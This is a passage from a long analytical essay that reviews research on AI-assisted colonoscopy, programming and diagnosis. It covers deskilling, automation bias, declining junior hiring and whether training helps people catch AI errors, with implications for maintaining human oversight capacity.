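Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera image during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the lining; adenomas are one kind). The doctor still steers the tube, judges what is in the box and removes any polyp. The software takes over work only in the first of the four steps, noticing, which is much less than AccComp's program took over.

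### The fall at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021. In a trial at these clinics, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

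The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be anything from minor to severe.

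The researchers then adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the reason for the examination and differences between doctors. The odds of finding an adenoma were still lower after the software arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). Applied to the original rate of 28.4%, this odds ratio would give about 21.5%, so the adjustment did not make the fall smaller.

The rate fell at all four clinics. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, it fell by 12.1 points, while the two clinics that started at around 22% lost much less. Five of the 19 endoscopists, whose combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The best observers may have had the most skill to lose. But these five had done only about 40 examinations each in the first period, so some may have been lucky then and returned to their usual rate in the second. Budzyń and colleagues mention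 this possibility, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

### What else could explain it

The clinics also became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried because they had more patients, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

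People from a waiting list may also have fewer adenomas than the people a clinic sees first. The second group of patients was slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients.

The days with AI offer a partial check. In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients when the software was on, or 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the doctors had become worse only when the software was off, their rate with it should have risen above the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. It was lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Something may have reduced detection on both kinds of day, such as a rush of new patients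 or a general loss of attention that the software only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation based on the doctors' behaviour. They add that earlier trials may have overstated AI's advantage, because doctors in the comparison groups may also have been doing worse than usual.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on a decision aid become less motivated and less focused without it, and such a lapse of effort could pass quickly. To rule out a drift in skill for unrelated reasons, they also argue that endoscopists with this much experience would hardly change within a few months. The same argument makes it doubtful that a few months of part-time AI use eroded skills built over decades.

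Another objection is that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. I find this objection weaker than the one about workload. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate. The number per colonoscopy varies more from patient to patient, so the same fall is harder to tell from chance. Detection of advanced adenomas did stay level, but they are rare, and a fall of a fifth would fit within the study's margin of error.

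### The letters and the reply

In one of several letters the journal published about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that detection without AI fell but call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the software to point out polyps may focus less on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs if the software is absent or misleading. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule practice with the software off.

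Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about how doctors look at the screen. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes around the image less when AI was on, as if they were waiting for a box to appear. They are also concerned about serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, because Budzyń and colleagues did not count them in the detection rate.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also agreed that the loss could be larger for serrated lesions, which are mentally harder to spot, and that evidence on less experienced doctors is scarce. Mori has received fees from Olympus, which made the software in the study, but that interest would be unlikely to favour this result.

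### Later studies found no lasting loss

The best study since then, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away altogether. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that, unlike an adenoma count, doesn't require a laboratory result.

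| Share of colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that their rate after it was removed was about the same as before they had it, so these doctors had neither gained nor lost skill by using the software. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed overall, with three improving and three getting worse. The margin of error for the experienced group allows for a fall of about five percentage points, but not for one quite as steep as in Poland.

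Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, perhaps because they had never relied on it, in which case stopping would not have affected them. A count that leaves out the smallest polyps also can't show whether doctors became worse at seeing those.

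A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, matching patients in the rooms with and without AI. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the rest stayed level. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the study team included developers of the software. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a modest loss of skill from using AI.

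A letter about the Japanese data raises a different concern. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. This is possible, but an invasive cancer is usually easier to see than a tiny polyp. The hospital also did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

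The evidence on beginners is even more limited. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had learned without it, but the study covered only six endoscopists.

Outside endoscopy, researchers have mostly tested how AI affects doctors while they are using it. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight radiology residents assess 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into their software. This design can measure the benefit of AI assistance but not any skill lost over years of using it. Experiments in mammography and pathology show automation bias in specialists, which can occur without any loss of skill. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation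 or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost unaided skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

If a clinic buys the software and it works, most patients will have their colonoscopy with it on, so a loss that appears only when it is off may be acceptable if doctors find more with AI than they ever did without it. The strongest evidence of such a gain comes from *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026). The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, randomly chose which of its facilities would get the software first. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that got it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1%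 at the 97 that didn't.

Suppose a clinic gains 4.2 points on every colonoscopy with AI, as the American facilities did, and loses 6.0 points on every one without it, as the Polish clinics did. If 5% of 1,000 patients have the examination without AI, the clinic finds adenomas in about 40 more of the other 950 and misses them in three of the 50. It is ahead by 37 patients. The gain and the loss cancel out when the share of colonoscopies without AI reaches

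$$s = \frac{4.2}{4.2 + 6.0} \approx 0.41$$

So the clinic would do worse overall than it had before buying the software only if AI were off for more than about two in five patients. If the Norwegian result is right and there is no loss, the clinic would not do worse however often AI was off.

The Polish figures alone give a much worse result. Counting colonoscopies with and without AI together, the four clinics found adenomas in 331 of 1,382 patients after the software arrived, or 24.0%, compared with 28.4% before. If the fall was due to busier clinics or different patients, it is little evidence about the effect of AI. If it was due to AI, the clinics would have done better without the software. The calculation with the American gain therefore assumes that doctors become worse at finding adenomas only when the software is off, which the Polish study leaves in doubt.

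A rise in a doctor's adenoma detection rate with AI may also help patients less than an equal fall without it harms them. The rate predicts cancers, probably because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. Software can raise it without making anyone more careful, mostly by pointing out very small adenomas. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), which covers 17,604 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients with AI and 27.3% without it, but they did not find advanced adenomas more often. But if a doctor's rate falls when the software is off, the cause may be careless inspection, which also misses larger growths.

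Cancer is the outcome that matters, and there is still little evidence on how AI in colonoscopy affects it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces cancers or deaths. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference abstract in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. This is encouraging, but the abstract compares two periods, and other things may also have improved. The evidence is stronger in breast screening. HealthDay (2026) describes a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women, in which there were 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings with AI support, compared with 1.76 when two radiologists read the images without AI.

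An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. A patient whose appointment falls on a day when the software is down gains nothing from the 950 others and, if the Polish result holds, would have been better off at the same clinic before it bought the software.

### What this means for a fallback plan

The Polish doctors were very experienced and kept working without AI on many days, yet they still found less. Seniority and occasional manual work may therefore not be enough to prepare fallback staff, at least for the first days after a system fails. The wholesaler's clerks would probably be in a worse position, because the agent processes whole invoices, while the doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves. The clerks would also have to take over during a failure, with a backlog growing, whereas the clinics switched the software off on ordinary days.

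A company can avoid the Polish study's main weakness by measuring its staff before it introduces the AI system. It should record how many errors they find, how long they take and what kind of cases they get, because it can't reconstruct these figures later. Then it can repeat the test with the AI switched off. Real errors may be too rare for this. The Polish study needed more than 1,400 colonoscopies to detect the fall, and if one invoice in 500 is wrong, a clerk could check invoices all day without finding an error, so the wholesaler would have to plant some. Even then, it should not read too much into small changes, since a clerk who catches 17 of 20 planted errors one year and 15 the next may only have been unlucky.

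The test should last more than a day. If the clerks do badly on the first morning but are back to their old standard by the third, they were out of the habit, and the plan should start slowly, with fewer cases or a second person checking. If they are still doing badly after two weeks, they need training. Colonoscopy research hasn't yet shown which of these problems endoscopists have, but a company can find out for its own staff. Aviation and nuclear power have more experience with how much regular practice to require. For medicine, Mori told Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

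If a company waits until the system has failed to retrain people, the training comes too late for the first weeks. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a simple calculation. If staff lose 10% of their checking ability each month and new training takes four months to have an effect, a company has to start with about 37% more ability than the minimum it needs. The percentages are assumptions that a company would have to replace with its own.

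Gan and Gan also describe a measure that works immediately, having people flag more doubtful cases while the AI is off. In their model, a weakened team detects 21.5% of errors if it wrongly flags 5% of good cases, and 50.6% if it wrongly flags 20%. At the higher rate, the wholesaler's three clerks, who can process 300 invoices a day by hand, would query about 60 good ones a day instead of 15, and somebody would have to answer those queries.

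## Programmers who learn with AI assistance

The Polish endoscopists had spent decades learning to find adenomas before any software helped them. A programmer who starts work now may have AI assistance from the first day, so she might never learn to do the job without it. Several experiments, many of them with programmers, have tested what people learn when they work with AI assistance.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

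In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers, recruited online and paid $150 each. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer. All used the programming language Python every week, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half of them could ask a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the whole solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI. The session lasted just under an hour on average.

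Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on the company's fellowship programme. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

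The two groups differed most on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For example, if a programmer leaves out "await" before a two-second pause, the program skips the pause and prints a warning, and she has to find out how Trio runs functions to understand why. AI users seldom saw such warnings because the assistant's code usually worked the first time.

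Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
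| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and finished slightly sooner, so AI needn't get in the way of learning. But the groups are tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the participants also chose how to use the assistant. More curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions, and they would probably have done well on the quiz anyway.

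The trial's larger gap is that it provides little evidence about beginners, since only four of the 52 participants had less than four years of experience. The others could already debug ordinary Python, and the skill they failed to pick up was debugging programs that use Trio. Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after one hour of learning, but a programmer's general ability to find faults takes years to develop. They also told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them the same however much they learned. Many workplaces do the same, but these are poor conditions for learning.

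In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, even after a warning. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check the screen recordings. A company that asks its staff to practise without AI may have the same problem.

### Why an overseer has to know how to debug

Debugging covers the first two steps of an intervention, noticing a fault and understanding it. A company can give an engineer a stop button and a good backup, but she won't use them until she suspects that something is wrong. Suppose an AI-written change charges one customer in a thousand twice, but the code runs without errors and reads well. To find the fault, she has to ask what happens when a payment times out and the program tries again, which she is more likely to do if she once wrote the same bug herself.

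The junior and senior engineers interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) described this ability in almost the same words, as knowing what not to do. All eight juniors said they could now get good results without the struggle that university assignments used to involve. One said, "I don't know what not to do." Another interviewee described learning through the distress of being wrong repeatedly over a very long time.

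These are people's own impressions, and nobody tested the juniors' skill. Experienced programmers have complained before that newcomers skip the hard parts. Most programmers today have never managed a computer's memory by hand, and they rarely need to, because the software that does it for them is very reliable. The complaint matters more for AI-written code because companies still rely on people to catch its mistakes.

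A refresher course can restore a skill that a person once had. At the Finnish accounting firm, that could help Sue, whose skill had decayed, but not Amy, who had never developed it. The difference is probably greater with debugging, because much of the skill consists of cases a person has worked through and can't easily be written down as rules. If a company plans two days of refresher training before its staff take over from a failed AI system, that may be enough for staff like Sue, but not for those like Amy.

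The company will also have trouble noticing this problem. A fall in an endoscopist's detection rate can be measured against the rate before the software arrived, but a programmer who has always worked with AI has no earlier score. The company would have to test her against what the job requires, by giving her a broken program and no AI assistant.

### Experiments that found losses, and some that found gains

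Programmers increasingly use agents that edit code directly, and Shen and Tamkin expected these to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does. In a related study, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their code without seeing it, and afterwards added features to it without the agent.

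The agent users built better websites in less time than the chatbot users but understood their code much less. They did slightly better when they had to extend it, but only because they started from a better website. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, the agent users did worse. They preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less.

With the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming built better websites. With the agent, novices built websites as good as those of more knowledgeable students but understood their websites less. A manager who judges juniors by the code they deliver would therefore have trouble telling which of them are learning.

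In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 89% on a programming task, compared with 69% for those who didn't. On a quiz about the content straight afterwards, the AI users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, 12 of the 29 AI users couldn't recall any line of their submitted code, compared with one of the 26 others. Recalling a line is a modest test, since programmers look things up all the time. The quiz is more informative because the gap was about the same after two days (39% against 52%), so the AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

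Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it right afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays without AI a week later. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. Students who had it do the work for them lost their advantage within the week, but this group probably had fewer than ten students.

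Participants in both this experiment and Shen and Tamkin's had GPT-4o and up to 35 minutes, but the results were opposite. The subject may explain some of the difference, since a test of facts and concepts doesn't require finding a fault. The instructions probably matter too. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn the topic and paid them according to how well they did, so the students had reason to use the assistant as a tutor. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had good reason to get the code working and move on. If this is right, what juniors learn with AI at work depends partly on whether their employer gives them time to learn and cares whether they do.

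Contractor and Reyes summarise the few experiments that tested working people without AI after they had used it, and the results are mixed. Customer support agents seem to have learned from their AI assistant. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults with less education kept some of their gains when tested without AI, though the test came straight after the task. An AI tool for drafting patents improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not juniors. This last result is the most worrying for companies because it suggests that people must already know the field to learn from what the AI writes.

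In a trial with about 100 law students, those who used AI early in an assignment did better later, even after the researchers took it away. Daniel Schwarcz, who helped run the trial, describes it in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The comparison group also had AI, but only for editing at the end, as the blog Midwest Frontier AI notes. The trial therefore doesn't compare AI users with people who never used it.

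### Fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI

A beginner can only learn on the job if a company hires her. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into fifths. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10% in the other three. Compared with their less exposed peers, young workers in exposed jobs were therefore behind by

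$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

The gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no similar gap among experienced workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

The gap arose because companies hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, even as those already employed became less likely to leave or lose their jobs over this period. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly work with it.

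Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth, but only about nine points behind after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI could be holding back graduates, or AI could be reducing their employment because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

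### Could remote work be the cause?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have been too quick to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may pick up the effect of remote work. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared.

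Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring. Supervising beginners remotely takes more of a senior colleague's time, and beginners learn more slowly when they can't watch others work. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback. The timing also fits. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

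Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune (2026) that he wasn't convinced, because the study measures remote work indirectly and AI use even less directly. The first objection is only partly fair, since Lambert and Schindler also found the same decline at firms and in regions whose job advertisements had offered remote work. The second is stronger, because they inferred AI exposure from people's occupations, and a poor measure of AI use makes its effect look smaller. But they simulated this problem and concluded that the measure would have to be implausibly bad to explain their result. Cappelli also said that employers mostly use AI as an excuse for not hiring.

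Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from about 18 points to 15. The two studies don't contradict each other as directly as this result suggests, because one counts young employees and the other the junior share of new hires. ChatGPT can't have started a decline that began before its release. But most offices had settled into remote or hybrid work by 2023, so remote work alone doesn't easily explain a gap that kept growing until June 2026. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that nobody can yet estimate. The title of the University of Warwick's *remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* is more confident than the paper justifies, since Lambert and Schindler say they haven't ruled out strong effects of AI.

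The cause matters for human oversight mainly because it determines the remedy. Companies can bring juniors and seniors into the office on the same days if remote work is the problem, but that won't replace the tasks beginners used to learn from if AI is now doing them. Either way, people who don't get a first job now won't be experienced reviewers later.

### An invented hiring freeze

Suppose a software company has 40 senior engineers, who review every change to its code. It hires ten juniors a year. Becoming senior takes eight years, and half of the juniors leave before then. Each year five juniors are promoted and five seniors leave, so the number of seniors stays at 40.

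In 2026 the company finds that AI can do most of what its juniors did, and it hires none for three years. It saves 30 salaries, and it still has 40 seniors in 2033 because the juniors it hired before 2026 keep moving up. In 2034 nobody is ready for promotion, and the number of seniors drops to 35, then to 25 by the end of 2036. If reviewing took each senior ten hours a week in 2026, it now takes 16, even if AI tools haven't increased the number of changes as they did at the company He and colleagues studied.

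The company can't correct this quickly. If it hires ten juniors a year again from 2029, five people a year will become senior from 2037, which only replaces the five who leave. Doubling its intake in 2034, when it first notices the problem, would bring no extra seniors until 2042. It could hire seniors from competitors, but if they also stopped hiring in 2026, the lack of training will have caused a shortage of seniors.

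Each company has a reason to let others train beginners. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais, which found that hiring an inexperienced worker also shows other employers how good that worker is. The first employer pays to find out, but the worker can then move to another company. Firms therefore hire fewer beginners than would be good for them as a group.

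The example assumes that the work will still need senior reviewers in 2034. If AI systems can check code reliably by then, the company will have been right to save the money. Nobody can know this in 2026. A company that trains too many engineers will have paid some unnecessary salaries, but one that trains too few may need eight years to make up for it.

The company could also end up with the same shortage without a hiring freeze. If it keeps hiring ten juniors a year but has them pass every task to an agent, it will have 40 seniors in 2036, some of whom may never have found a difficult bug by themselves. Its headcount would look healthy, as the Finnish accounting firm's did.

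### IBM's decision to hire more beginners

IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US that year. Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) reports that its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, and that IBM would have to rewrite the jobs. The company plans to hire across all its divisions, including software developers. In IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*, LaMoreaux says the company needs new beginners because without them, in three to five years, "there's no pipeline."

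Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that IBM declined to say how many people it would hire, so the size of the commitment is hard to judge, and tripling a very small number is easy. IBM also sells AI tools and advice for human resources departments, so it benefits from the idea that AI and young workers go together. But hiring costs money even if it brings good publicity, and LaMoreaux's argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, which makes it harder to dismiss as tools improve.

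IBM expects its entry-level staff to validate AI output for quality and bias, and to understand whole systems. Beginners used to learn this by writing the routine code and documents that AI now produces. Juniors who go straight to checking may be like the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study, who had good work in front of them but didn't understand it well enough to correct it.

IBM's article describes one way around this, from Matt Beane, who studies technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara. SkillBench, a company he founded, breaks a team's work into small tasks and scores each one for how much AI speeds it up and how much a person learns by doing it. Teams automate the tasks that teach nothing and keep those that teach a lot for people. Beane sells this service, and the article gives no results from it. The hard choices involve tasks that score high on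 both, because a company that leaves them to juniors loses the time AI would have saved.

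## Whether training helps people catch AI errors

IBM expects its entry-level staff to check AI output, and the wholesaler expects the same of its three remaining clerks. Companies usually offer such employees a course, which may encourage them to use AI more, by showing what a system can do and how to write a good prompt (the instruction a user types), or may teach them to find the system's mistakes. Lessons in using a system can make people worse at finding its mistakes, because learning to get good results from it gives them more reason to trust it.

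To judge a course, a company needs to know both how often people accept correct output and how often they reject wrong output. Either measure alone can mislead, because a clerk who approves everything the agent does never blocks a correct payment, and one who queries everything never misses a wrong one.

The rate at which people follow correct advice and the rate at which they override wrong advice can move in opposite directions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of displaying advice from an AI system that was correct in 75% of cases. With one display, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The fall in caught errors was too small to rule out chance, but people were clearly readier to agree with the AI and no better at telling good advice from bad. Their share of sound decisions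 still rose, from about 62% to 67%. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75%, so average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested how doctors with AI training would cope with errors planted in AI advice. The study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% in each of the study's two groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

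Half of the doctors got unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the doctors had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who received the errors chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

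Those are averages over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three.

After 20 hours of training, doctors in the trial still lost 14 points when they were given bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost just as much, or more.

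The size of the fall is also hard to interpret because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. In another trial with doctors in Pakistan trained to use AI, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% and those who couldn't scored 42.6%. If good advice helps that much, a doctor who spots a planted error and falls back on her own knowledge will still score well below a colleague who got the right answer from ChatGPT. Some of the 14-point fall may therefore come from the lack of good advice. A third group working without AI would have shown how much.

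The report on that other trial concludes that doctors need AI education, but that trial had no untrained group either. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. So even trained doctors failed to use good advice in that trial, and they failed to screen out bad advice in Qazi's.

Experience in the work itself offers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A company that dismisses its most experienced staff and sends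 the others on an AI course may therefore end up with weaker oversight, although these experiments were not designed to compare experience with training.

### When an overview made consultants faster

A 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group raised the possibility that a short course could make people worse at catching AI errors. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported the experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026.

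About half of them worked on a case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus a prompting overview, with videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

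| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 clearly made consultants less accurate. The further fall of about ten points with the overview is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large almost one time in ten. The evidence for a difference in speed between the two AI groups is stronger. Consultants who had seen the overview may have trusted the tool more and spent less time on the interview notes, but the figures don't show whether they did.

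The overview worked as intended on a set of creative tasks that GPT-4 handled well, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market. Consultants who had seen it did slightly better work than those who had only the tool. It taught them to use AI, but on the brand case they needed to doubt it. A warning didn't help much either. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, writes that even participants who had been told about possible wrong answers did not challenge the output.

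The coherence scores are worrying for reviewers because graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' arguments as clearer and more persuasive, even when the conclusion was wrong. A partner at the firm who read the recommendations without checking the interview notes would have thought the wrong ones written with AI looked better than the wrong ones written without it.

The result rests on a single case, and current models would probably do better on it than GPT-4 did. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failures to over-reliance on AI, not ignorance of the task. A better model will make fewer errors, but a consultant who expects it to be right will still have a reason to skip the notes.

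### Remedies that researchers have tested

The cheapest remedy is a one-sentence warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. The task was easy: they had to judge whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones. For the first 60 samples, an AI system gave suggestions, and its errors always went in the same direction, either missing the disease or reporting it where it was absent. Participants then classified 25 samples alone.

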